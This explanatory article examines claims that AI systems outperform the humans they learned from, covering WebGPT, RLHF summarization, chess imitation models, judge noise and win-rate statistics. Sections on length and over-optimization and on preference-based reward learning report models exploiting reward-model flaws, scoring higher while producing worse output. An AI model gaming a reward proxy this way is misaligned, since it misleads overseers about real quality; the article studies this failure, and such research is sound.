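# What claims that AI outperforms its human demonstrators actually establish

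## What does it mean to say that an AI beats the people it learned from?

Many AI systems learn a task, such as writing summaries, answering questions, translating sentences or playing games, from records of people doing it. Several research groups have reported that a model trained this way outperformed the people it learned from. OpenAI reported this of WebGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that answers questions with the help of a search engine. The model learned from freelance contractors who demonstrated how to search and how to write up what they found. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), judges preferred the model's answers to the contractors' 56% of the time.

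What that figure means depends on what role the contractors played in training, how the judges compared the answers, and how large an advantage 56% is.

### From demonstration to comparison

A demonstrator is a person whose recorded work a system learns to imitate. WebGPT's demonstrators answered about 6,000 questions, most of them from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, using a simplified browser that recorded their searches, clicks and quotations. A reference is a human-made output stored in a dataset. Researchers may use it as a training target, as a standard of comparison, or as both. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used Reddit users' summaries as both.

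Training on such material starts with imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning or supervised fine-tuning. This adjusts the model to make each recorded step more probable, given everything before it. The procedure does not measure quality, so a demonstrator's lazy answer counts as much as a careful one. Nakano and colleagues did not expect imitation alone to make a model win more than 50% of comparisons with its demonstrators, though they thought it might if the model was less erratic than they were.

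People then contribute a second kind of work. A judge looks at two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. From many such picks, engineers train a reward model, whose job is to predict which of two outputs a human judge would prefer. It gives every output a score r, and the scores translate into a probability:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. OpenAI collected about 21,500 comparisons for WebGPT and trained the final reward models on about 16,000 of them.

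Engineers commonly use the scores in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Engineers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the imitation-trained model, because a reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data. Best-of-n needs no further training. The system generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The WebGPT model that reached 56% combined imitation learning with best-of-64. The team left out reinforcement learning because it added so little to that combination.

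The last role is the human comparator, a person whose work is compared with the AI's, whether or not the AI learned from that person. WebGPT's demonstrators were also its comparators, but in a study of literary style they were different people. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 individual authors, then compared its output with imitations of the same authors by writers with Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degrees. The 30 authors were the demonstrators and the MFA writers were the comparators. Readers preferred ChatGPT's imitations to the MFA writers', but this doesn't establish how ChatGPT would have compared with the authors themselves.

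Newer training runs often have no clear group of demonstrators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's 2022 recipe, which began with roughly 10,000 mostly human-written examples, with Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024. Tülu 3 begins with about a million examples, most of them written by other models. It ends with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which depend on checking whether an answer is correct and involve no model of human taste. The people such a system is compared with may have taught it nothing. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, uses outside experts in this way. It judges models against the deliverables of industry professionals, who were recruited to set tasks from their own jobs.

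### Four claims under one headline

"AI outperforms humans" can mean that judges prefer the AI's output to the demonstrators' output. It can also mean that the AI scores higher than the demonstrators on an objective measure, such as games won, questions answered correctly or programs that pass their tests. Some readers will take it to mean that the AI is superhuman, which in careful use means better than the best humans on a stated task, under stated conditions and by a stated measure. Others will take it to mean that the AI is reliable, which depends on how often and how badly it fails across all the inputs it will meet, including unusual and hostile ones.

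None of these claims follows from the preference result, as WebGPT illustrates. Its answers won 56% of comparisons with the demonstrators' answers, but it fell short of human performance when Nakano and colleagues ran it on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions built around popular misconceptions. There, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3. The study did not test whether WebGPT could beat the best human researchers, since the comparators were contractors who spent about a quarter of an hour on each demonstration. The team also warned that WebGPT could make more mistakes than people on questions unlike those it had trained on. When asked about wishes and dreams, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

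An AI can have a high win rate and still fail terribly in some cases. Suppose an assistant gives slightly better advice than a person in 99 cases and dangerous advice in the hundredth. It would win 99% of comparisons, but few people would want to use it. A win rate doesn't measure how much better or worse each output was. Ruling out a rare failure also takes far more tests than establishing an average preference.

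Studies of summaries, answers or chat usually test only whether raters prefer the AI's output to that of the particular people who supplied the data. Games are different because the rules determine who won.

### Five things to ask of any comparison

To interpret a preference result, a reader needs to know who the humans were, what time, tools and pay they had, who judged, which tasks the researchers sampled, and what statistic they reported. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers who cite a human baseline should report much of this, including the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Such detail is scarce, and many papers have no human baseline at all. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, 146 papers present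 a human baseline and 305 do not. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks made up of questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and only one gave a time limit for its human participants.

"Human" covers a wide range of people. WebGPT's contractors usually had an undergraduate degree and had passed a paid trial of a few hours. Fifty-six of them supplied the demonstrations and comparisons, but the five most productive provided about half of the data, so "human performance" there depends heavily on a few people. GDPval's professionals needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. They had 14 years of experience on average.

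The conditions people work under can alone decide whether a model beats them. Kang and colleagues put the same 960 image questions to 20 models and to people under four viewing conditions. Thirteen models beat people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question. Only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Human accuracy was 66.9% in the first condition and 81.0% in the second, and even in the second people could not zoom in. WebGPT's demonstrators could use the same browser as the model and were paid by the hour, so they had no direct incentive to rush. But they each submitted one answer per question, while the model drafted 64 and submitted the one its reward model scored highest. Professionals spent an average of seven hours on each GDPval task.

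Whether an AI beats the people it learned from depends partly on who judges the comparison and what criteria they use. When Chakrabarty and colleagues gave ordinary prompts to leading models, MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human writing for quality in blind comparisons, while college-educated general readers preferred the AI's. WebGPT's judges checked whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each statement, without doing their own research. That is easier to settle than whether the statement is true. Some studies now use a model instead of human judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to grade GDPval tasks, and reports that the model agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 71.9%. With so few comparisons, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 85%.

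A result supports conclusions only about the kinds of tasks tested. GDPval's public set has 220 tasks, five for each of 44 occupations. Each is fully specified and can be done at a computer in one go. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people, and they found that models did worse when the instructions gave less context. Matching people on these tasks would be a real achievement, but still some way from being able to do the whole job as well as they do.

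The result also depends on how ties are counted. Suppose an AI wins 30 of 100 comparisons, ties 30 and loses 40. Its score is 30% if only outright wins count, 45% if a tie counts as half a win, and 60% if ties count as wins. The 60% figure sounds like a victory, even though the AI lost more often than it won. GDPval's headline figure counted ties as wins. Graders rated 47.6% of deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original test, as better than or as good as the expert's. Newer models have since reached roughly 74% on that measure. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the GDPval leaderboard, charts outright wins by default and offers wins plus ties as an option.

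The choice of statistic can also make a margin look larger. Chakrabarty and colleagues report an odds ratio of 8.16 in favour of the fine-tuned AI among MFA-trained readers judging fidelity to an author's style, which corresponds to a win probability of 0.74. The ratio is so large because it divides the odds of a reader choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of a reader choosing the human one. This squares the ordinary odds, giving (0.74/0.26)², or about 8.1. Majority voting also enlarges a margin. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that, by majority vote, experts preferred human writing to prompted AI writing for quality in 82.7% of cases. If three independent judges each favour the same side 73% of the time, their majority will favour it 82% of the time.

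### How big is 56%?

The win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which judges prefer the AI's output, with a tie usually worth half a win. One way to get a feel for its size is to borrow the Elo scale from chess, which turns an expected score p into a gap between two players' ratings:

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A 56% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 42 points on the Elo scale. A rate of 65%, roughly what Stiennon and colleagues reported for their best model after adjusting for length, corresponds to about 108. In chess, the ratings associated with successive titles from Candidate Master to grandmaster are about 100 points apart, so 65% corresponds to roughly the gap between one title and the next, and 56% to less than half of it. Elo ratings are relative, so an AI's 42-point lead over a group of contractors doesn't show how it compares with specialists.

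A win rate p is also an estimate from a sample. With n independent comparisons, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the true rate will lie within two standard errors of the estimate about 95% of the time. For a 56% win rate over 200 comparisons, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so the range is 49% to 63%, or from 6 rating points behind to 92 ahead. For a 65% win rate over 200 comparisons, the range is 58% to 72%, which is well above the 50% expected from equal players.

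*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule for choosing a study's sample size. To have a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5% significance level, a study needs about 2.63/δ² judgments, where δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. Halving δ quadruples the number of judgments needed. At a true win rate of 56%, the rule requires 731 judgments. A study with 200 is too small to detect that difference reliably, so a non-significant result would not show that the AI and the people are equal.

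| Win rate | Rating gap | 95% range with 200 comparisons | Judgments needed (Lee's rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 45–59% | 6,575 |
| 56% | 42 | 49–63% | 731 |
| 65% | 108 | 58–72% | 117 |
| 75% | 191 | 69–81% | 42 |

These numbers hold only if each comparison adds new information, and often it doesn't. In GDPval, each model produced three deliverables per task, and three graders assessed each deliverable. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model but only 220 tasks. Comparing nine times per task can't show whether a model happens to be better suited to those tasks than to others.

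### When judges make mistakes

Judges often disagree with one another. WebGPT's judges agreed on 73% of comparisons and GDPval's experts on 71%. Such noisy verdicts can still support a claim of superiority, because random noise shrinks the measured lead of the side that is ahead.

Suppose that one output in each pair really is better, and that each judge independently identifies it with probability a. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens a² + (1 − a)² of the time. Setting this equal to 0.73 gives a ≈ 0.84. Now let q be the share of pairs in which the AI's output really was better. Judges pick the AI when it is better and they are right, or when it is worse and they are wrong, so the observed win rate is

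w = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a), and therefore q = (w + a − 1) / (2a − 1).

An observed 65% then implies that the AI was better in about 72% of pairs, and an observed 56% implies about 59%. Random mistakes move results towards 50%, because a judge who chose by tossing a coin would pick the AI about half the time, however good it was.

The correction is rough because Nakano and colleagues count half an agreement when one judge is neutral and the other picks a side, and because real pairs vary in difficulty. There may also be no right answer for the judges to find. Among the general readers in the fiction study, agreement about the quality of prompted writing barely exceeded chance (a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Many of those readers presumably liked different things, and for them q has no clear meaning.

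Mistakes that judges share are a more serious problem. Suppose an AI's answers are better than the human ones in half of the pairs and worse in the other half, but longer. In 20% of pairs, every judge prefers the AI's answer because of its length, regardless of quality. In the remaining 80%, the judges behave as before and split evenly between AI and human. The AI's observed win rate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50, or 60%, even though it is no better than the humans. Agreement between judges rises from 73% to about 78% because they now make some of their mistakes together. Applying the noise correction to these figures would give an estimate that the AI was better in 63% of pairs, which is even further from the true 50%. Hiring more judges with the same bias would only make the 60% more precise. It helps to test for the suspected bias directly, as Stiennon and colleagues did with length. When they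 controlled for it, their models' preference rate fell by about five points.

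## How can a learner do better than its teachers?

Nakano and colleagues thought that a model trained only by imitation might beat its demonstrators if it was less erratic. Psychologists had seen this happen half a century earlier, when simple weighted sums trained to imitate human experts outperformed them.

### Removing inconsistency

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. The psychologists judged 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression, the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's judgments. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit the regressions,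 so this was a very simple form of imitation learning.

The typical psychologist's judgments had a correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. For the typical model, the correlation was .31, and 86% of the models did better than the psychologist they copied. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, 72% still did better.

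The models won because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may judge the same profile differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer. Goldberg's equations show how much this matters. Let G be how closely a psychologist's weighting of the scores agrees with the best possible weighting, R_e how well the best weighting predicts the diagnoses, and R_s how closely the psychologist sticks to their own weighting. Then:

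model's accuracy = G × R_e

psychologist's accuracy = G × R_e × R_s + anything the psychologist picks up that a weighted sum misses

For the typical psychologist, G was .68, R_e was .46 and R_s was .77. The model's accuracy is therefore .68 × .46, or about .31. The psychologist is less accurate than the model because inconsistency reduces that figure to about .24, and insight that the weighted sum misses adds back only about .04.

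The improvement is limited because a perfectly consistent copy still has the psychologist's weighting. If psychologists give too much importance to one of the scores, their models will too. The best possible weighted sum reached .46, well above the typical model. Averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists gave .35, which also beat the typical model. Modelling that average brought no further gain, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

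A model can evidently beat its teachers without having learned anything subtle from them. Nine years after Goldberg's study, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes compared the models of the psychologists with formulas whose weights were random, except that each score counted in the right direction. On Goldberg's data the random formulas averaged .30, almost as good as the models, and a formula that weighted every score equally reached .34. Equal weights also beat the models of human judges in the four other prediction tasks Dawes examined.

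The effect is common but usually small. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies of such models. The models were more accurate than the people they copied in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain in correlation of .07. The gain was .03 over experts and .12 over novices, but the analysis found no clear evidence that expertise explained the difference.

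### What a majority vote can fix

A learner trained on many people can also cancel out mistakes that differ from person to person. Suppose 25 chess players consider a position with two plausible moves, and each independently has a 60% chance of choosing the better one. The chance that at least 13 of them choose it is

Σ (k = 13 to 25) C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25−k) ≈ 0.85

The majority is right about 85% of the time, although no player is right more than 60% of the time. Voting strengthens whatever most players favour, including their mistakes, so if each player has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 15% of the time.

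Shared mistakes also limit how much voting can help a group that is usually right. Suppose each player is right 80% of the time in two-thirds of positions and 20% of the time in the remaining third, where a tempting move is wrong. Each player is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority is now almost always right in the ordinary positions and almost always wrong in the tricky ones, so it is right only about 67% of the time, and adding more players would not help.

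When there are more than two options, the right answer can win a vote without a majority. If 20 out of 100 players choose the best move and the other 80 split evenly among ten worse ones, each worse move gets only eight votes.

A model can take something like this vote when it chooses its output. A chess model trained on many players' games learns roughly what share of them would play each move. Engineers can then sharpen these probabilities with a setting called temperature, T. They raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

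new probability of move i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

At T = 1, the move probabilities don't change. As T approaches zero, the model almost always plays the most probable move, the one that would win the vote. Suppose the best move has a probability of 40% and three blunders have 20% each. The best move's probability rises to 57% at T = 0.5 and to 84% at T = 0.25. But if one blunder has 45% and the best move 40%, lowering the temperature toward zero pushes the best move's probability toward zero too.

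### Chess models that outplay their training games

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this idea on games from Lichess, a chess website. They trained small language models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. The team gave the models each game as a string of text, without a picture of the board or a statement of the rules. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and the team repeated this at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

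At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. They beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. A model that samples moves in the same proportions as its teachers gets, on average, the average of their results, and an average cannot be higher than the best result in it. (This assumes that every teacher is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position.)

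Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but in some positions it rose by more than five. This makes sense if weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. When each player blunders differently, no single blunder gets many votes.

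The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its teachers' mistakes were not varied enough. In positions common enough to measure, the moves of players rated up to 1500 were less diverse than those of the weaker groups. As they put it, a player rated 1000 may resemble a noisy 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy 2000. However, the two successful models also stopped at around 1500, which may be the limit for a small model that plays without seeing the board. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

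How far the models surpass their teachers is also uncertain, because the models never played against people. Their ratings come from games against Stockfish, which the team had rated by playing it against other chess programs. Ratings can differ greatly depending on the opponents. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) note in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that the same chess network was rated 2895 against people online and 2299 in a tournament of chess programs. The benefit of a low temperature is better established, since the models faced the same opponents at every temperature.

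Each of the nine Maia chess programs learned to predict the moves of Lichess players at one level, from 1100 to 1900. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that each program plays better than the players it learned from, and compares the weakest to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes tend to average out. The weakest program's Lichess profile has shown ratings between 1520 and 1576.

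It is unclear whether the strongest Maia, trained on games by players rated about 1900, plays better than they do. Its Lichess profile has shown a rating of 1686 in blitz (fast games), which is below theirs. But Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, estimated Maia's level at 2138 from blitz games against people rated around 2500.

Maia also shows that players share many chess mistakes. Even when a player makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. In one position that Anderson and colleagues describe, the programs predict that players rated below about 1500 will choose a tempting but wrong move. A vote among those players would presumably choose it too.

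Strong players are harder to surpass in this way. The study that tested Maia against people also introduced Allie, a program trained on 91 million human games to imitate players of a chosen rating. Against opponents rated around 2500, Allie performed at 2136 when it sampled from the moves it predicted for players at that level. When it always played the move it considered most likely for a 2500-rated player, it performed at 2260, still about 240 points below the players it was imitating. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that adding search, which looks ahead through possible moves, made imitation-trained programs stronger in both chess and Go. Strong players also look ahead, and picking the most likely move without search may be a poor substitute for doing so.

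Zhang and colleagues' models made fewer of the mistakes that weak players make. The researchers say their result gives no evidence that a model can produce new solutions beyond a human expert.

### Combining what different people know

A model can also beat each of its teachers by learning different things from different people. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways in which a model trained by imitation can do this:

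- **Skill denoising** cancels out mistakes that differ from one teacher to another, as in the chess experiment.
- **Skill selection** uses each teacher's knowledge in the areas that teacher knows best.
- **Skill generalization** combines facts from several teachers to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

The team tested all three with simulated experts. They took a large network of facts, such as who holds which occupation, and replaced the real names with fictional ones so that a language model could not already know the answers. Each simulated expert had its own version of the network, with some facts correct and others wrong. The team then trained language models on short paragraphs based on these versions.

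In the denoising test, each expert's mistakes were independent of the others'. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The model can outperform its experts because those who know a fact all give the same answer, while the rest give different wrong answers. If the experts had all believed the same falsehoods, the model would have learned those instead.

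Skill selection can work even when most people share a misconception, as long as those who know better write more about the subject. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's, so each scores 70% on an even mixture of questions. If each writes 80% of the training material in their own field, a model that copies the material faithfully will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time, even without a lower temperature. If each writes only 20% of the material in their own field, the model will be right 58% of the time, which is worse than either of them.

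Abreu and colleagues prove a general version of this condition for two experts. For the model to surpass both, the expert who writes more on a question must, on average, answer it better. In their experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. The model approached perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Its accuracy fell as they wrote more about other things. Real people's writing may or may not meet this condition. Lawyers probably write more about law than cryptographers do, but on some subjects the uninformed may write the most.

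Skill generalization was much harder. Suppose one expert knows where a person was born and another knows the mayor of that town. Naming the mayor of the person's birthplace requires both facts. The researchers trained a model with about a billion parameters on the individual facts, along with 80,000 examples of such two-step questions that a single expert could answer. It learned the individual facts almost perfectly, but it correctly answered only 34% of the questions that required facts from different experts, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies.

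Varying the wording of the training paragraphs raised the model's score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step, such as the name of the town, raised the score to over 60%. Once the model has written the town's name, it only has to recall one expert's fact at a time, so the task becomes skill selection.

These experiments show that a model can answer questions that no individual teacher could. But the answers were implicit in what the teachers knew collectively, and two teachers could have found them by talking to each other. Abreu and colleagues exclude the discovery of new skills from their framework.

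### Choosing with feedback

Demonstrations show what a person managed to produce on one occasion, but reward models add information about which of two outputs a person thinks is better. Both outputs may be better than anything that person could have produced.

Judging work is often easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but checking that 89 × 97 is the answer takes seconds. A reader may notice that a summary leaves out the main event without being able to write a good summary. If people can recognize work that is better than their own, a model trained on their judgments can surpass them.

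There are exceptions. Checking a summary for subtle errors may require reading the whole article, which is much of the work of writing the summary. People can also notice the right details and still reach a poor overall judgment. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity. The ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients survived, but a regression on the recorded features did predict survival. A reward model trained to reproduce the overall ratings would have learned almost nothing about survival, even if it predicted the ratings accurately.

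Best-of-n, the simplest way to use a reward model, samples n outputs and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Even a perfect reward model can only choose from the outputs it receives. If 5% of a model's outputs are excellent, the chance that a batch of 64 includes at least one excellent output is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. If only one output in a thousand is excellent, the chance is about 6%.

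A standard formula describes how far this selection moves a model from its original behaviour. Rank all the outputs the model might produce by their reward score, and let u be an output's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. An ordinary output is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n outputs is n × u^(n−1) times as likely as an ordinary one to fall at position u. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of the distance between two probability distributions, is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs. The average of log u for the best of n outputs is −1/n, so

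distance = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula is exact if no two outputs have the same score. With n = 64, the distance is 3.17 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The ratio also shows that selection makes an output at most n times as likely as before, so an output that the model produced once in a million attempts would appear at most 64 times in a million.

The table shows how much quality such selection might add if output quality follows a bell curve. Gains are in standard deviations above the model's average output. The last column is for the case where reward scores have a correlation of .5 with true quality.

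| Outputs drawn (n) | Distance (nats) | Gain with perfect scores | Gain with correlation of .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 1.17 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.25 | 1.62 |

Even when scores track quality only moderately well, choosing the best of 64 outputs raises the average result to about the 88th percentile of the model's ordinary outputs. If those ordinary outputs are about as good as the demonstrators' work, selection alone could give the model a clear lead. Returns diminish quickly, though. Going from 64 outputs to 1,024 means generating 16 times as many and adds less than half a standard deviation. The last column is optimistic for large n, because very high scores are often a sign of a reward model error. In experiments with summaries, heavy optimization eventually made quality fall.

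Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. With the usual penalty for drifting, set at β times the KL distance from the original model, the best solution in theory is

new probability of an output ∝ original probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose β is 0.5, and 1% of the model's outputs score two points higher than the rest. The formula multiplies their odds by e⁴, or about 55, so they would make up 36% of the new model's outputs. An output with an original probability of zero would stay at zero. In practice, very unlikely outputs pose a similar problem because training can reward only outputs the model produces.

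Miłosz and colleagues observed this limit in chess. They started with a network that had learned to imitate a program that searches many moves ahead, but that chose its own moves without searching. They then trained it further by rewarding it for winning games against itself. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9% of a set of 100,000 chess puzzles, up from 93.9%. In 71% of the puzzles the original network had failed, the correct move had been its second choice. The further training recovered none of the solutions to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%.

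In this experiment, feedback mostly promoted good moves that the network had almost chosen. The run was short, and the training method kept the network close to its starting point by design. Programs that learn through much longer self-play can move far beyond human play.

Which skills improve also depends on what the feedback rewards. Miłosz and colleagues trained another version of the network only on puzzles. It improved more on tactical puzzles than any other version they tested, but its playing strength fell by about 260 Elo points.

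### Extrapolating beyond the best demonstration

A learner can use a ranking of demonstrations to work out how to do better than any of them. If a video game player gets further on each of several successive attempts, an observer might infer that the aim is to move forward, and that going further still would be better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a system based on this idea.

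T-REX receives a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It learns a function that assigns a reward to each moment of play, so that the better demonstration in each pair has the higher total. It learns this function with the same comparison formula that engineers use to train reward models, applied to whole stretches of behaviour. A reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for behaviour with the highest total reward, which may be much better than the best demonstration.

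Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, with 12 ranked demonstrations for each. It beat the best demonstration in seven games and scored more than ten times as much in Q*bert. The demonstrators in this main test were partly trained game-playing programs rather than people. Their mediocre play left a lot of room for improvement, and the games' scores provided an objective check. The result shows that a learner can do much better than its demonstrators when it correctly infers what they were trying to do.

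Several aims can explain the same ranking, so the learner may infer the wrong one. If the better attempts in a game also last longer, the learner might treat survival as the goal and avoid anything risky, including moves that would score points. If survival and score always rise together in the demonstrations, the learner cannot use them to correct this mistake.

Tien, He and colleagues (2023) studied such errors in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, mainly with simulated robots. Their learned reward functions predicted preferences between unseen pairs of examples very accurately, yet robots trained to maximize those rewards often performed badly. Training pushed the robots into situations unlike any in the examples, where the predicted reward was high but the true reward was low. Errors in the preferences and irrelevant features that happened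 to accompany success made the problem worse. A reward function can therefore be accurate when tested on behaviour like the demonstrators' and still be wrong about the better behaviour it was meant to find.

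## Who wrote the summaries that models were found to beat?

Summarization was one of the first prominent cases of a language model beating its own demonstrators, who were ordinary Reddit users. People who write long posts there often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues trained models to imitate these summaries, trained them further with human feedback, and asked judges to compare the models' summaries with the posters' own.

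### Reddit posters and trained judges

The team started with about three million posts and kept 123,169. The posts they kept came from forums that the general public could follow and had TL;DRs of 24 to 48 tokens, or roughly 18 to 36 words. About two-thirds were about relationships. If anything, the filtering raised the quality of the human summaries, because very short TL;DRs were usually poor and the reward model gave the discarded summaries lower scores.

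The posters were still at a disadvantage. Nobody paid them or told them what a good summary should contain, and they wrote for readers who had the whole post in front of them. But the judges assessed how well a summary would inform someone who could read nothing else. In one example, a 20-year-old asks for advice about the first real date of his life, although he has had a girlfriend before. His TL;DR calls it a "first date after 3 years in a relationship", which someone without the post could easily misread. The model's summary says it is his first ever date and he will be cycling to the beach.

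The judges were about 80 contractors, according to OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI paid them by the hour. They went through paid training, and the researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' own judgments often enough. Before reading a post or comparing two summaries of it, a judge wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that the judge might have overlooked after reading the post. In the main evaluation, judges agreed with the researchers on 73% of comparisons, and with each other equally often.

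The judging was careful, but it gave the models an advantage over the posters, who knew nothing about the judges. Contractors had supplied about 65,000 comparisons for training, so the models had learned a great deal about what these judges liked.

The models needed human feedback to beat the posters. A model trained only to imitate the posters' TL;DRs won 43% of comparisons with them, while a model a tenth of its size, with 1.3 billion parameters, won 61% after training with feedback. The researchers ran both at a temperature of zero. The consistency this setting provides helped chess models outplay their teachers, but it was not enough for the imitation-only model to beat the posters.

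The largest feedback model, with 6.7 billion parameters, won about 70% of its comparisons. Judges also rated summaries from 1 to 7, and gave this model's summaries a 7 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' TL;DRs and 20% for a model of the same size trained only by imitation. The feedback model improved most in coverage, or how much of the important information a summary included. Some of its summaries were still inaccurate.

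### Length and over-optimization

A longer summary can cover more, and the models learned to write summaries close to the maximum length. To separate length from quality, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judges' choices. In simplified form, it is

log-odds that judges prefer A to B = quality of A − quality of B + c × log(length of A / length of B)

where c measures how strongly length influences the choice. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and leaves an estimate of what judges would have preferred at the same length. For the largest model, this lowered the win rate from 70% to about 65%. In log-odds, that is a fall from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounted for roughly a quarter of the model's lead.

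The adjustment is reasonable, partly because the team had planned for it. They excluded very short TL;DRs so that human and model summaries would overlap in length, which the regression requires for a fair comparison. But the adjustment corrects only for length, so the 65% still includes the effect of any preference the judges shared for other features of the models' writing.

The reward model had a stronger bias towards length than the judges did. The researchers asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model preferred the improved versions. When the edit made a summary longer, the larger reward model chose the edited version about as often as people did. When the edit made a summary shorter, people chose the edited version about three-quarters of the time, while the reward model chose it less than two-thirds of the time.

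Errors like this do more damage the harder a model is trained to score highly. To see how much damage they could do, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an earlier version of the reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the imitation-trained model. As the penalties weakened, judges liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the predicted scores kept rising. Eventually, higher predicted scores went with worse summaries.

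OpenAI gives an example of an over-optimized summary. The original post is by a 28-year-old man asking whether he is too old to take up gymnastics, and the summary starts "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends in swearing. The models that beat the posters had a KL divergence of 14 to 18 nats from the imitation-trained models, compared with about 250 for a model that the team used to illustrate over-optimization. Beating the posters therefore depended on stopping the optimization at the right point, which the team could find only by going back to human judges.

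### Would better demonstrations have closed the gap?

The models behind the 43% and 61% results were trained on different amounts and kinds of human work. The imitation-only model learned from whatever posters had written, while the feedback model also learned from thousands of hours of paid, supervised judging. In a fairer test, people would have spent the same number of hours writing careful demonstrations for a model to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues say this would have been too expensive.

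A year later, some of the same researchers ran such a test on short passages from books (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). The same trained contractors both wrote summaries and compared them. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Each comparison took about 1.8 minutes to collect, less than a third of the time a demonstration took.

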